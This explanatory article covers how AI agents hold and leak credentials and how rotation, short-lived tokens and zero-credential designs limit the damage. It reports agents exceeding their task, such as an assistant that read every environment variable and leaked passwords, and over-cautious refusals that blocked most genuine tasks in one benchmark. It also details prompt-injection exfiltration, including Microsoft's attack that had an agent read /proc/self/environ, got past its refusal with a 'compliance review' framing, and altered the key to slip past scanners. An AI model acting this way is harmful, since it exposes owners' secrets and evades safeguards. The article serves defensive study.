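# Removing secrets from AI agents: credential rotation, short-lived tokens and zero-credential designs

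## What credentials are and how AI agents come to hold them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action, such as searching a mailbox, editing a file or querying a customer database. Most of the services used for these actions accept requests only from authorized callers, so the agent needs a credential, which is anything that proves a caller is authorized. Passwords, API keys, tokens and private keys are all credentials. Most are also secrets, meaning that they prove authorization only while outsiders don't know them. A secret that an agent holds can end up in its prompts, logs or answers, and anyone who finds it there can call the service from their own computer. Engineers reduce this risk by replacing keys regularly, restricting what each key permits, issuing tokens that expire within minutes or hours, or keeping the key out of the agent altogether.

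Stealing a key is different from misusing the access it gives. An attacker who copies a key can use it without the agent. An attacker who plants instructions in a document the agent reads may never see the key, but can still get the agent to use it to delete a file or send an email. A measure that prevents copying can leave planted instructions as effective as before.

### The loop, and one call through it

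*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's own machine. The program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, tool descriptions, some facts about the machine and the user's message. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to run a shell command. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model produces a message for the user. When the user replies, the harness includes the earlier messages and tool calls in the prompt along with the new message.

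A model's context is the text it reads at each step. The actions it chooses run in the agent runtime, which is made up of a process, files, environment variables and a network. A key can be in the runtime for months without appearing in the context. But if a command prints the key, it enters the context, and the harness then sends it to the model provider with every later request until the history is shortened.

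Suppose a developer wants an agent to list the open bugs in a private code repository. She first goes to the code host's website and creates an API key, a single string that gives a program direct access to the service, then pastes it into a configuration file. When the agent starts, the harness copies the key from the file into an environment variable, a named value that a process passes on to the programs it starts. The developer asks which bugs are still open, and the model responds with a tool call that contains the names of the tool and the repository but not the key. The tool's code reads the key from the environment variable, puts it in the request's Authorization header (a line of metadata sent with the request) and sends the request over an encrypted connection. The code host checks the key and returns a list of bugs, which the harness adds to the context.

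So the key has been in a file, in a process's memory and in one outgoing request, without needing to enter the model's context. The call to the model works the same way in Codex, where Bolin's harness sets an Authorization header on the request, outside the prompt. But if the developer's agent also has a shell, the model can write a command that refers to the variable by name, and the shell fills in the value. The model can also write a command that lists every variable, which returns the key as tool output.

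### Bearer tokens and OAuth

The header in this example typically carries a bearer token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for such tokens, defines this as a token that any holder can use in the same ways as any other holder. The service requires no further proof, such as a signature from a private key. An ordinary API key works the same way, whatever its provider calls it.

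OAuth is the standard way of giving a program limited access to someone's account. It replaced the practice of users giving outside applications their passwords. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with that practice: each application had to store the password, got far more access than it needed, and kept that access until the user changed the password, which cut off every application at once. Under OAuth, a user who wants a printing service to fetch her photos logs in at a server that the photo site trusts. That server then issues the printing service an access token with a specific scope (the set of actions and resources it permits) and lifetime.

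An access token often comes with a refresh token. The printing service sends the refresh token only to the server that issued it, never to the photo site, and gets a new access token in exchange when the old one has expired. Jones and Hardt's sample response contains a refresh token and an access token that lasts 3,600 seconds, so a program that stores both can keep its access for much longer than an hour.

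### How the keys arrive

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. A small program called an MCP server offers tools to the agent and makes the calls to the service. The protocol's rules on credentials depend on where that server runs. Remote servers that support authorization should follow an OAuth-based flow. Under the March 2025 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025), a local server, which communicates with the agent over standard input and output, should "retrieve credentials from the environment". The November revision, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), keeps this rule.

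That flow covers only the connection between the agent and the MCP server. According to Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026), the specification does not cover how the server authenticates to the service behind it, which may involve a password, an API key or an OAuth token. Many services do not support OAuth, so the tool asks the user for an API key. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) reports that these long-term keys typically reach the server as command-line arguments or environment variables, often from configuration files that the host application manages.

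Two security companies have tried to measure how common this is. Both sell products for managing agents' identities and credentials, so neither is neutral.

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) covers 5,205 GitHub repositories that Astrix Security found in a search for MCP servers. Astrix used a language model to read each repository's README file, which explains how to install the software. Of the servers, 88% required credentials. Static credentials, meaning API keys and personal access tokens that stay valid until someone replaces them, were used by 53% of servers and OAuth by 8.5%, while the model could not identify the type for 26.4%. Among API keys, 79% came from environment variables. About 30% of the repositories did not contain real MCP servers, and the search favoured popular projects.

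A README shows what developers tell users to do, which is weaker evidence than the code or a live installation. It also can't support Skverer's remark that the keys are "rarely rotated". The main finding is more reliable, because even if every unclassified server used OAuth, OAuth's share would be only about 35%, against 53% for static credentials.

Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse* examines agents in use, including what the company calls agentic chatbots. These are chat assistants, such as custom GPTs, that employees have connected to company systems. For these chatbots, 51% of external actions used hard-coded credentials (keys written directly into the configuration) instead of OAuth. The figure is hard to generalise from because the data come from the company's customers and the report gives neither a sample size nor a method. Its similarity to Astrix's 53% means little, since Astrix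 counted published servers and Token Security counted configured actions.

In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*, Token Security's chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, gave a plausible explanation for why people hard-code keys. It is the fastest way to make a demo work, and the business users who build many of these chatbots know about passwords and API keys but not OAuth.

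### Why a secrets manager is not enough

The usual remedy for keys in files is a secrets manager, a service that stores encrypted secrets and releases them to programs that can identify themselves. It suits programs with fixed behaviour. For example, a payroll program fetches the database password each night, opens a connection, runs the same queries and exits. An engineer can read its code and list every place the password goes.

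Along with its survey, Astrix released a tool that fetches the key from a secrets manager and starts the MCP server with the key in an environment variable. This is an improvement because the key is no longer in a configuration file. But the key is still in the runtime, in the same kind of variable that Astrix criticized in the survey, and Skverer concedes that the tool doesn't change how long the key lasts or how much access it gives.

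With an agent, an engineer can't list every place a credential might end up. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of a company that sells a credential vault for agents, contrasts the few trusted processes of a conventional application with what an agent adds: a lasting conversation, retrieved documents, execution traces, messages between agents and output that users see. Each can end up holding a copy of whatever enters the context. Some of the text that steers the agent also comes from outsiders, who can use prompt injection: they place text in material the agent reads to make it follow their instructions.

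The Japanese technology site @IT gives a hypothetical example. A company gives its agent three API keys, for inventory, customer records and email, in a settings file that the agent loads as environment variables. Weeks later, while handling a customer enquiry, the agent reads outside data containing an instruction to send the credentials in its environment variables to an outside address, and it does so. Where the keys were stored mattered, because the planted instruction would have failed if the agent's commands had been unable to read the variables. The article claims that storage was never the issue and that such keys were safe while a person with judgement was using them, which is only partly right. The payroll program has no judgement either, and it was safe with the password because its code fixed in advance where the password would go.

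### Ambient authority

An agent can have access that nobody deliberately gave it. Code has ambient authority when it inherits every permission of the process it runs in. *Ambient Authority*, the Docs.rs documentation of a small programming library, defines the term as anything a program can do to the outside world that isn't represented by a handle, which is an explicit reference to one particular resource.

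Ordinary operating systems generally let a program do whatever the user who started it can do. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) note in *Capability Myths Demolished* that systems based on access lists in practice group processes under broad identities such as user accounts, and that they know of none that treats each running process as a separate subject. A calculator that Alice starts can therefore open any file Alice can open, which people accept because a calculator doesn't need to open them.

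A coding agent on Alice's laptop gets the same access, and its behaviour depends on what it reads. Token Security found that 68.6% of its customers' agents were local ones like this, and writes, "To the target systems, the agent is the user." If Alice has logged in to her code host from the command line, every command the agent runs may be logged in too, even though she never gave it a key. A sandbox (a restricted environment for running code) can reduce this access, but only for what runs inside it. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies to Codex's own shell tool, while tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

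Programs on cloud machines can often request a token in the machine's own name from a fixed internal address. An agent without stored keys could request one too, so Kenney and colleagues list the absence of such an "ambient identity" as a separate property to test.

### Three properties, and four meanings of "zero credentials"

The harm a credential can do depends on who can read it, how long it works and what it permits. Jones and Hardt advise keeping bearer tokens from unintended parties, issuing them for an hour or less, and restricting where they are valid. The three properties are independent. Someone holding an administrator's token can delete a database even if the token lasts only ten minutes, while a read-only key to one public folder is nearly harmless even if it never expires.

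Rotation replaces a credential with a new one and invalidates the old one. This shortens the exposure window, the time during which a leaked credential still works, but the new credential usually goes to the same places and permits the same things. Narrowing reduces what a credential permits without changing who can read it or how long it lasts. Removal changes who can read the credential, but the credential keeps its authority. Kenney and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own product: "a valid token with write authority remains a valid token with write authority", wherever it is stored.

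Older security research distinguishes permission, what an actor is allowed to do, from authority, what it can bring about, and Karp uses this distinction in a mailing-list exchange (Nicol, Karp and Miller, 2026). Someone with permission to call a service that updates a database on request has the authority to make that update, and an agent can be in the same position without holding any key.

The phrase "zero credentials" can therefore describe at least four arrangements, which differ in what an attacker who controls the agent's actions can still do.

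| Meaning | What the agent runtime still holds | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| No long-lived key | A token that expires by itself | Copy the token and use it elsewhere until it expires, or use it through the agent |
| No key in the context | The key, in a file or an environment variable | Make the agent print or send the key, if its commands can reach it |
| No key in the runtime | Nothing that the service itself would accept | Send requests by way of whatever holds the key |
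| No authenticated access | Neither a key nor a route to one | Only what any stranger can do at that service |

An agent that uses one-hour access tokens fails even the "no long-lived key" standard if the refresh token stored next to them lasts for months. Keeping the key out of the context is the easiest standard to meet, since the developer with her bug list did it with a plain configuration file.

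In a strict zero-credential design, the agent runtime contains no secret that the target service would accept. Developers usually build this with a credential broker, a separate service that holds the real key and attaches it to the agent's requests outside the runtime. The runtime may still hold a credential for the broker, and an attacker who steals it and can reach the broker gains much of the access the key would have given. A no-access design also removes the agent's authenticated route to the service. The agent might then work only from public pages or files that a person has exported for it, and it could not check the private repository for open bugs.

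## How keys leak from an agent

The developer who wanted a list of open bugs put her key in a configuration file. She could also have pasted it into the chat, a common habit that Kenney and colleagues use to illustrate their five-stage account of how a key leaks:

1. Introduction: a reusable secret enters the system in a message, a prompt template, a source file or a tool's configuration.
2. Propagation: the system copies the secret into the context, the conversation history, logs, memory, generated code and error messages.
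3. Trigger: something brings about the disclosure or misuse of the secret, such as a prompt injection, a malicious tool response or an ordinary error by the model.
4. Execution: the service accepts the credential and carries out whatever it permits, such as reading, deleting or publishing data.
5. Persistence: a long-lived bearer token goes on working outside the agent and the session in which it leaked.

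Leaks don't always follow this order. A developer who publishes a script with her key in it leaks the key without any trigger, and an attacker's instruction can cause the first copy. The stages still help show what a given measure can prevent. Kenney and colleagues argue that keeping keys away from the agent eliminates introduction and propagation, because most of the places that would hold a copy never receive one, though it doesn't prevent misuse of the agent's access.

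### Where one pasted key goes

Say the developer pastes her key into the chat and asks for a list of open bugs. The key is now in the context, and the model provider may receive it dozens of times during a long task. The chat application saves the conversation, including the key, so she can return to it the next day. If the harness logs each run, the key is in those logs too.

Agents with long-term memory make copies that are harder to find. They save notes to a file or a vector store (a database that retrieves passages by similarity of meaning), and a note containing the key can re-enter the context weeks later during an unrelated task. The key is also copied when the developer asks for a script that fetches the bugs every morning and the model writes the key into the code as plain text. If the script fails, the error message may quote the whole request, including the header with the key.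 Deleting the original chat message doesn't remove any of these copies.

*Soei* (2026), a paper on keeping reliable records of what coding agents do, covers 45 agent sessions from five months of one developer's work. Credential-like strings appeared in 1,326 records across 16 of the sessions. The developer typed only 44 of those records, as prompts. The agent produced the other 97% or so, as 654 messages and 628 arguments passed to tools. A stricter search for recognizable tokens found 208 matches to five different tokens, an average of roughly 40 copies each. This is one person's history, and some of the strings may have come from files the agent read instead of a prompt. But it fits the pattern Kenney and colleagues describe, in which a credential is introduced once and then copied many times.

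Some of these copies are in places that many people can read. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) describes an agent platform that puts each agent's secret in the web address the agent connects to. By default, the platform logs the address of every request on the server, where operations staff, monitoring services and log-collection services can read it. The researchers found a working secret in the logs within 138 milliseconds of the start of a session, because the agent's process had also printed its environment variables there. The server accepted the secret and gave them full access to the agent's session, so they didn't need to trick the model or even talk to it.

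### Leaks without an attacker

The most detailed evidence on accidental leaks concerns skills, which are agent add-ons made up of written instructions for the model and, usually, scripts for the agent to run. A skill can often access whatever the agent can, including its environment variables and configuration files.

In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills listed on SkillsMP, a large skill marketplace, on 12 February 2026. They ruled out 8,343 with a keyword search for things such as key prefixes and references to environment variables. They then searched the rest for instructions that mentioned a credential near a verb such as "send" or "log", and for code that passed a credential to a function that transmits, prints or saves data. This left 3,156 candidates.

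They then ran each candidate in an isolated container with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They planted fake keys in environment variables and configuration files and, where a skill's documentation called for it, in the arguments given to the skill. Each fake key carried a marker that identified the skill, so the researchers could trace leaks. Each skill had three ordinary runs based on its advertised purpose and three attacked runs, in which the outside content it processed contained a prompt injection. They kept the 1,427 skills that showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or at least one attacked run.

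A fake key leaving the container was not enough to prove a fault, since a weather skill has to send its key to the weather service. Three researchers therefore compared what each skill did with what its documentation said it would do. They cleared 907 skills, classed 437 as vulnerable through carelessness and classed 83 as malicious. The 520 affected skills make up 3.1% of the sample and contain 1,708 separate issues. The malicious skills account for 337 of these, and the careless ones for the other 1,371:

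| Where the careless skills exposed keys | Issues | Share of the 1,371 | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Console logs, debug output and API responses | 1,007 | 73.5% | 352 |
| Source code, documentation and configuration files | 249 | 18.2% | 107 |
| Command-line arguments, process parameters and URLs | 110 | 8.0% | 77 |
| Shell history, temporary files and caches | 5 | 0.4% | 5 |

The first row is so large because agents learn what a command has done by reading its standard output (the stream to which programs print), which goes into their context. Programmers often add a line that prints the token to check that a login works. Forgetting to delete that line may do little harm in a conventional program, where the token appears on the programmer's own screen, but in an agent the token enters the context and can spread from there just as a pasted key does. Chen and colleagues found a Google Workspace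 skill that printed both the access token and the refresh token at login. Someone who could question the agent, or plant text for it to read, could then ask for them.

It is less clear how often these skills leak in everyday use. Chen and colleagues write that 466 of the 520 (89.6%) leak credentials during normal execution, but their own classification implies a lower figure. They classify 237 of the 520 as skills that leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs and qualified only because of the attacked runs. The other 283 (54%) met the study's standard for leaking in ordinary use.

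The overall prevalence estimate of 3.1% is probably too low, if anything, because the code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript and lost track of a key once the program copied it to another variable. Judging whether a leak was careless or deliberate is partly subjective, although the three reviewers mostly agreed.

An agent can also expose a key without a faulty skill. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes an agent that listed the programs running on a machine while debugging an experiment. The listing showed the full command that had started each program, and one command contained a cloud API key as a fallback value, so the key entered the agent's context as tool output. *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file, read all the environment variables on the computer instead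 and leaked live passwords. Listing processes and checking variables are ordinary debugging steps that would show an engineer the same secrets, but an agent also sends what it reads to another company.

### Keys in public code and public posts

A key that an agent copies into generated code is the most likely to end up in public. According to Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025*, GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting leaked secrets, found 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved sets of changes to code) that year. It also found that commits co-authored by Claude Code leaked secrets at roughly double the rate for public GitHub as a whole.

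According to the article, faster coding creates more credentials, and developers commit working prototypes before anyone has decided where to keep the keys. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the work. If people use Claude Code mostly for new projects that connect to many services, their commits would contain more keys with or without the tool. The article also reports a 34% increase over 2024, but the increase is only 21% when measured against the 23.8 million secrets for 2024 that Kenney and colleagues quote from an earlier GitGuardian report. GitGuardian has probably revised its count.

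Chen and colleagues found signs of AI assistance in the commit messages, such as a mention of Copilot or Claude, in about 72% of their cases of keys written directly into a skill. They do not give the share for skills without such keys, so the 72% may only reflect how common AI assistance is among all skills on the marketplace.

Agents can also publish keys in prose. Moltbook is a social network, launched in January 2026, where AI agents write the posts and their human owners can't post directly. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) scanned 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from the site's first nine days and found 572 strings that matched API-key patterns, about one for every 840 posts and comments. One was in the format of an Anthropic key. The researchers did not test whether any of the keys worked, and some could be examples, strings a model made up or expired keys.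 A single agent also produced more than 8,000 of the 25,376 potential security issues of all kinds that the scan found, so the totals are weak evidence of how a typical agent behaves.

In a much larger leak, the Moltbook platform itself exposed 1.5 million API tokens, along with OpenAI keys that agents had shared with one another in plain text, according to *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026). An owner who kept every key out of an agent's posts could still have lost the token that the agent used to log in.

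### When an attacker asks for the key

To steal a key by prompt injection, an attacker has to get the agent to read the attacker's text, get it to read the key, and get the key to somewhere the attacker can see. A coding agent that answers questions from the public may make all three steps possible in a single job.

In June 2026 Microsoft published an example involving the Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs Anthropic's agent inside GitHub's automation service. When somebody opens an issue (a bug report or request) in a repository, GitHub can start a job on a temporary machine, where the action builds a prompt from the issue's text and passes it to Claude. In a public repository, this text can come from a stranger. The machine often holds several credentials, including the API key for the model, a token for the repository and sometimes keys to cloud services.

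To protect against hostile text, Anthropic had designed the agent's Bash tool, which runs shell commands, to work in a sandbox with secrets removed from its environment variables. This protection switched on automatically for jobs that people without write access to the repository could start. But the Read tool, which opens files, ran in the agent's main process, outside the sandbox. On Linux, a process can read its own environment variables from the file `/proc/self/environ`. When Microsoft's researchers planted an instruction that led the agent to open this file, the Read tool returned the process's full environment, including the Anthropic API key.

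The key could then leak through any channel the job allowed, such as a comment on the issue, a web request or the job's log. Anyone can read a public repository's workflow files, so an attacker could check beforehand which channels were open.

Microsoft reported the flaw to Anthropic on 29 April 2026. Anthropic fixed it on 5 May in Claude Code 2.1.128 by blocking the Read tool from opening several sensitive files under `/proc`. Microsoft demonstrated the attack in its own test repository and reports no case of its use outside testing. But it began the research after seeing injection attempts in public repositories against AI workflows from several vendors. One was in an HTML comment, which is invisible on the web page but present in the raw text the model receives.

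The key was exposed because Anthropic had cleaned one tool's environment while another tool could still read the original. Environment variables belong to a process, so any tool running in that process can potentially read them, even one that seems harmless because it only reads files. The fix blocks the route Microsoft found but, as Microsoft describes it, leaves the key in the main process, so protection depends on Anthropic having listed every file that could reveal the key.

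Microsoft's broader advice for such workflows is a "Rule of Two", which says an agent should never have all three of untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. For example, a bot that sorts strangers' bug reports could read them and post labels, as long as it had no access to anything sensitive. The rule is easy to check, but it excludes many of the jobs people want agents for, such as answering a customer's email about an order, which involves all three.

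### How often agents give secrets away

In 2026, several research groups measured how often agents disclosed secrets when attacked. Their results range from under 2% to over 75%, depending on the model, the kind of attack and what the researchers counted as a leak.

In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw and two variants of it. OpenClaw is a personal agent that runs continuously on the user's machine with access to files, a shell and online accounts. The researchers planted marked fake credentials and checked nine output channels for them, including replies, outgoing messages, memory files and logs. Of their 406 tasks, 146 test whether credentials leave the agent. Many of these begin with a reasonable request from an honest user. In one group, the request leads the agent to read its own log,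 which contains credentials from earlier work.

The table compares the original OpenClaw with SeClaw, a version with added security features, on those 146 tasks. Attack success is the share of tasks that Niu and colleagues counted as successful attacks. Leaked share is the average proportion of planted credentials that got out. It is calculated from their security scores, which weight database passwords and cloud keys more heavily than minor tokens.

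| Model | Attack success, OpenClaw | Attack success, SeClaw | Leaked share, OpenClaw | Leaked share, SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 60.3% | 30.1% | 68% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 14.4% | 57% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.5% | 50.0% | 65% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.2% | 41.1% | 42% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.2% | 17.1% | 33% | 6% |

SeClaw's added security clearly helped both GPT models but made Gemini 3 Flash slightly worse. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the attack success rate rose while the leaked share fell, so whether SeClaw is safer with these models depends on the measure. Opus's 8.2% attack success rate on OpenClaw also looks less reassuring given its leaked share of 33%.

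Niu and colleagues explain why hardening can backfire. On OpenClaw, an agent writes a notification as free text and can leave the credential out. SeClaw replaces this with a tool that has a fixed field for the message body, and some models put the real credential there because the field requires a value. In another part of the test, malicious plugins succeeded every time on OpenClaw and on the other variant, NemoClaw. These plugins run as native code inside the agent's process and never pass through the model, so the choice of model made no difference. They failed every time on SeClaw, which does not load plugins of this kind.

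An attacker can also ask for a password without telling the agent to ignore its instructions. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models fake account details and tested them on simulated phishing pages. When the user supplied the link and asked the agent to sign in, the models submitted account information to the wrong place in 19.9% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 76.7% (Llama-3.1-8B) of phishing cases. When the task was only to sort an inbox that contained a phishing email, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 leaked account information in 1.8% of cases, but Qwen3.5-9B leaked it in 40.1%.

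One of the eight kinds of phishing in this test inflates the first set of results. These pages, an eighth of the cases, had the correct address but used an unencrypted connection, and the researchers counted any login as a leak. Opus 4.8 signed in to 90.6% of them, which accounts for more than a third of its overall leak rate of 31.2% when told to sign in. Sending a password this way is a real mistake because anyone on the network path can read it, but it is different from giving the password to an impostor. Opus signed in to only 9.4% of the pages with misspelled addresses.

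*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) reports the highest figure in its title, but it used a simpler test. The attacker talks directly to the model and tries to extract a string hidden in its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. The string had no meaning, so it gave less sign of needing protection than a recognizable password would, and the researchers tested no defences. The result is a good argument against putting keys in system prompts, but it can't predict how often an agent would reveal a real one.

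None of these tests estimates how often attacks succeed against agents in actual use. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of risks in AI-assisted programming, notes that no benchmarks measure leakage under realistic conditions in automated build systems, where Microsoft found its flaw.

### What refusals, redaction and scanning catch

The first barrier to a leak is the model itself, which may refuse to reveal a key. Microsoft expected Claude to refuse to print an obvious API key, and its researchers got around this by presenting the task as a compliance review and having the model alter the key before writing it out. The refusal depended on the model recognizing what it was being asked to reveal, and both tactics made that harder.

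Refusing to use credentials also stops an agent from doing legitimate work that requires them. In Ahmed and colleagues' inbox test, Opus 4.8 leaked in only 1.8% of phishing cases but failed to complete 88.3% of genuine requests. Wording the user's request more cautiously kept leaks at or below 3.1% for all five commercial models, but they completed no more than 4.2% of the genuine tasks. Better information worked better than caution for GPT-5-mini. When the researchers gave it the official address and told it to compare, its leak rate when asked to sign in fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and it completed more of the genuine logins than before.

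A redaction program finds and replaces secrets in text before the text reaches the context, a log or the model provider, so it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Chen and colleagues recommend redacting standard output, which would prevent many of the leaks from forgotten print lines in their study. Most redaction tools search for patterns. Many providers start their keys with a fixed prefix, so a rule that looks for the prefix followed by enough random characters will catch an ordinary key with few false alarms.

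Many secrets have no distinctive pattern for a scanner to match. *NovaFabric* (2026), an October paper on a tool that records agent runs, lists secrets that the tool's scanner misses, including passwords, private-key files, bearer tokens, database connection strings and several cloud providers' keys. A September paper on the same tool, also called *NovaFabric* (2026), reports a test in which the scanner missed a planted token in all ten runs. The test was at fault, because the scanner did not support the token's format. When the researchers planted 14 credentials in supported formats, the scanner redacted all of them in every run. Pattern matching cannot isolate some keys. Older keys for the database service Pinecone, for example, are UUIDs, a standard identifier format that the tool also uses to label its runs, so a rule that removed the keys would also remove the labels.

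Even a good pattern misses an altered key. A pattern describes the key's shape, and an attacker who can steer the model can have it write the key in a different shape, such as in pieces or in another encoding, then restore the original. Microsoft's test used this method to get past GitHub's secret scanner, which hides known key formats in logs and issues. Comparing the output with the exact key instead of a general pattern would help with unfamiliar formats but not with alteration. Adding rules for particular alterations helps only until the attacker picks another.

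Keys can also end up in pieces without an attacker splitting them. Xia and Park planted 852 credentials in 200 simulated agent sessions, some of them split across turns or embedded in longer strings. Redaction with labelled placeholders still leaked 23.5% of the credentials, because a reader could reassemble the pieces. Redaction can also make the agent fail at its tasks. When Xia and Park replaced private values such as file paths and keys with generic labels, all four models they tested completed only 2.5% of a set of workflow tasks, compared with 93.5% to 100% on the original text. The models needed text in the format of a path or a key to write a valid command.

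Their own system, SlotGuard, gives the model realistic fake values and swaps the real ones back in on the user's machine when a command runs. It also tracks fragments and variants of each secret. In the same tests it leaked none of the 852 credentials, and the models completed 89.5% to 100% of the tasks. The tests used synthetic sessions with known secrets, and Xia and Park say their detector can miss secrets in real sessions.

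SlotGuard also addresses a different threat from Microsoft's. It hides secrets from a model provider that might retain them, but it relies on the user's machine and tools being trustworthy. If a planted instruction got the agent to send the fake key to an attacker's address, SlotGuard might replace it with the real key before sending the request, unless a separate check blocked it.

Filters on an agent's output have had modest results against attacks. SeClaw includes one, and Niu and colleagues found that the average success rate of the credential attacks it was supposed to stop fell from 42.6% to 30.5%. They point out that such leaks are often partial. An agent may hide the API key but reveal the database password, or keep both out of its reply but write them to the log. A filter therefore has to cover every channel, and a rule that can only allow or block an action is poorly suited to partial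 leaks.

Secret scanning usually checks stored material, such as the code in a repository. It is good at finding keys that a developer or an agent has committed by accident, but only after the fact. It also can't find secrets that were never stored. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* notes that an agent can leak a secret through temporary output that never reaches a file. In Microsoft's attack, a web request could have sent the key out without leaving anything in the repository to scan.

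Secrets found by a scanner still need checking. GitGuardian's survey found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for MCP servers, and *Agent Authenticator* (2026) reports that 2,117 of them, about 9%, were valid. A valid key keeps working until its owner revokes it, so deleting it from the file is not enough. Earlier versions and other people's copies of the repository may still contain it.

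## What rotation does and what it leaves exposed

An owner can rotate a key on a schedule or in response to a leak. Either way, rotation takes several steps, and a mistake in any of them can leave an attacker with access after the owner thinks the rotation is complete.

Suppose the developer with the bug-listing agent decides to replace her key. She would normally work in this order:

1. Issue a new key at the code host while the old one still works.
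2. Distribute the new key to every place that needs it, such as a configuration file or a secrets manager.
3. Move every dependent program to the new key.
4. Revoke the old key.
5. Check for access that an attacker could have created with the old key, such as extra keys or accounts.

Both keys work during steps 2 and 3 so that her programs keep running. If she revoked the old key first, the agent and any script that relied on it would fail until she updated them. After a known leak, that outage may do less harm than the overlap, which gives the thief more time to use the old key.

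### Issuing and distributing the new key

Before issuing new keys, the owner has to work out which keys may have leaked, and these can include keys that the compromised program never held. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) describes such a case at Cline, which makes a coding agent. In December 2025, Cline set up a GitHub job in which Claude sorted issues from the public and could run shell commands. A prompt injection in an issue's title could therefore make Claude run an attacker's code.

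The job could do little more than read the repository and write to issues. But it shared a cache of reusable files with the nightly release job, which had access to the keys for publishing Cline's software. An attacker could plant files in the cache, and when the release job loaded them, the attacker's code would run with access to those keys. Cline therefore had to replace the publishing keys too.

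The new key then has to reach the programs that need it, and an attacker who can still read the place where it arrives gets it too. This may have happened to Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source security scanner. According to Aqua's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's GitHub automation in late February 2026 and extracted a privileged access token. The Trivy team rotated its credentials on 1 March, but Aqua later found that the rotation had been incomplete and the attacker still had working credentials.

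On 19 March the attacker published a malicious version of Trivy and redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of its GitHub add-on to code that stole secrets from users' build machines. The team contained this attack within about three hours, but the attacker got back in on 22 March and published more malicious software.

OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), the attack's entry in a public vulnerability database, gives a possible reason the first rotation failed. The team took a few days to rotate the credentials instead of revoking them all at once, so the attacker could have used a still-valid token to read the new secrets. Aqua's account doesn't confirm this, but the risk exists in any rotation where one credential gives read access to the place that stores the others. The owner has to revoke that credential before putting new secrets there.

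Accidental leaks can expose the new key in the same way. When a developer permanently approves a command in Claude Code, the program saves the command to a settings file, including any secret in it. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of such files. If a developer replaces her key and then permanently approves the same command with the new one, Claude Code saves the new key to the same file.

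### Moving every program to the new key

A program that reads its key from a file before each call picks up a replacement immediately, but many agents use a copy that the harness put in an environment variable at start-up. Editing the file doesn't change that copy, so the agent has to restart or reload its settings. Restarting hours into a task may lose unfinished work.

tianpan.co's *Agent Credential Rotation*, a blog post, describes what can happen if nobody restarts the agent. It keeps sending the old key and the service keeps rejecting it, while the agent's process looks healthy to monitoring software. People may notice only hours later, when bug reports have stopped turning into GitHub issues. The post gives no measurements, and the failure need not be silent, since services normally return an error when they reject a key. Whether a person sees that error depends on the harness.

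The model usually does see it, and may search the computer for another key, much as the coding assistant in Udinmwen's report did when its configuration file was missing. An agent with long-term memory may also find the old key in its notes and try it.

These problems tempt owners to leave the old key active until they are sure nothing uses it, which may take a long time when agents write their own scripts and notes. If the service keeps usage records, an old key with no recent requests is probably safe to revoke. Recent requests are harder to interpret because they could come from a forgotten script or a thief.

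### Revoking the old key

Cline's rotation failed at this step. The security researcher Adnan Khan had reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline did not act until he published it on 9 February. Within 30 minutes of publication, Cline removed the vulnerable job and began replacing keys. It replaced the tokens for two extension marketplaces but deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line program. The team then checked npm's management page for the organization, which showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one.

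On 17 February someone used the exposed token to publish an altered version of Cline's program that also installed OpenClaw on users' machines. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Rizwan found no other changes, so the damage was small. He estimates that users were exposed for about eight hours, while the altered version was the current one. The token had kept working for eight days after Cline thought it had revoked it. Cline now tests the credential itself during a rotation instead of relying on a dashboard. A simple test for an API key is to send a harmless request with the old key and confirm that the service rejects it.

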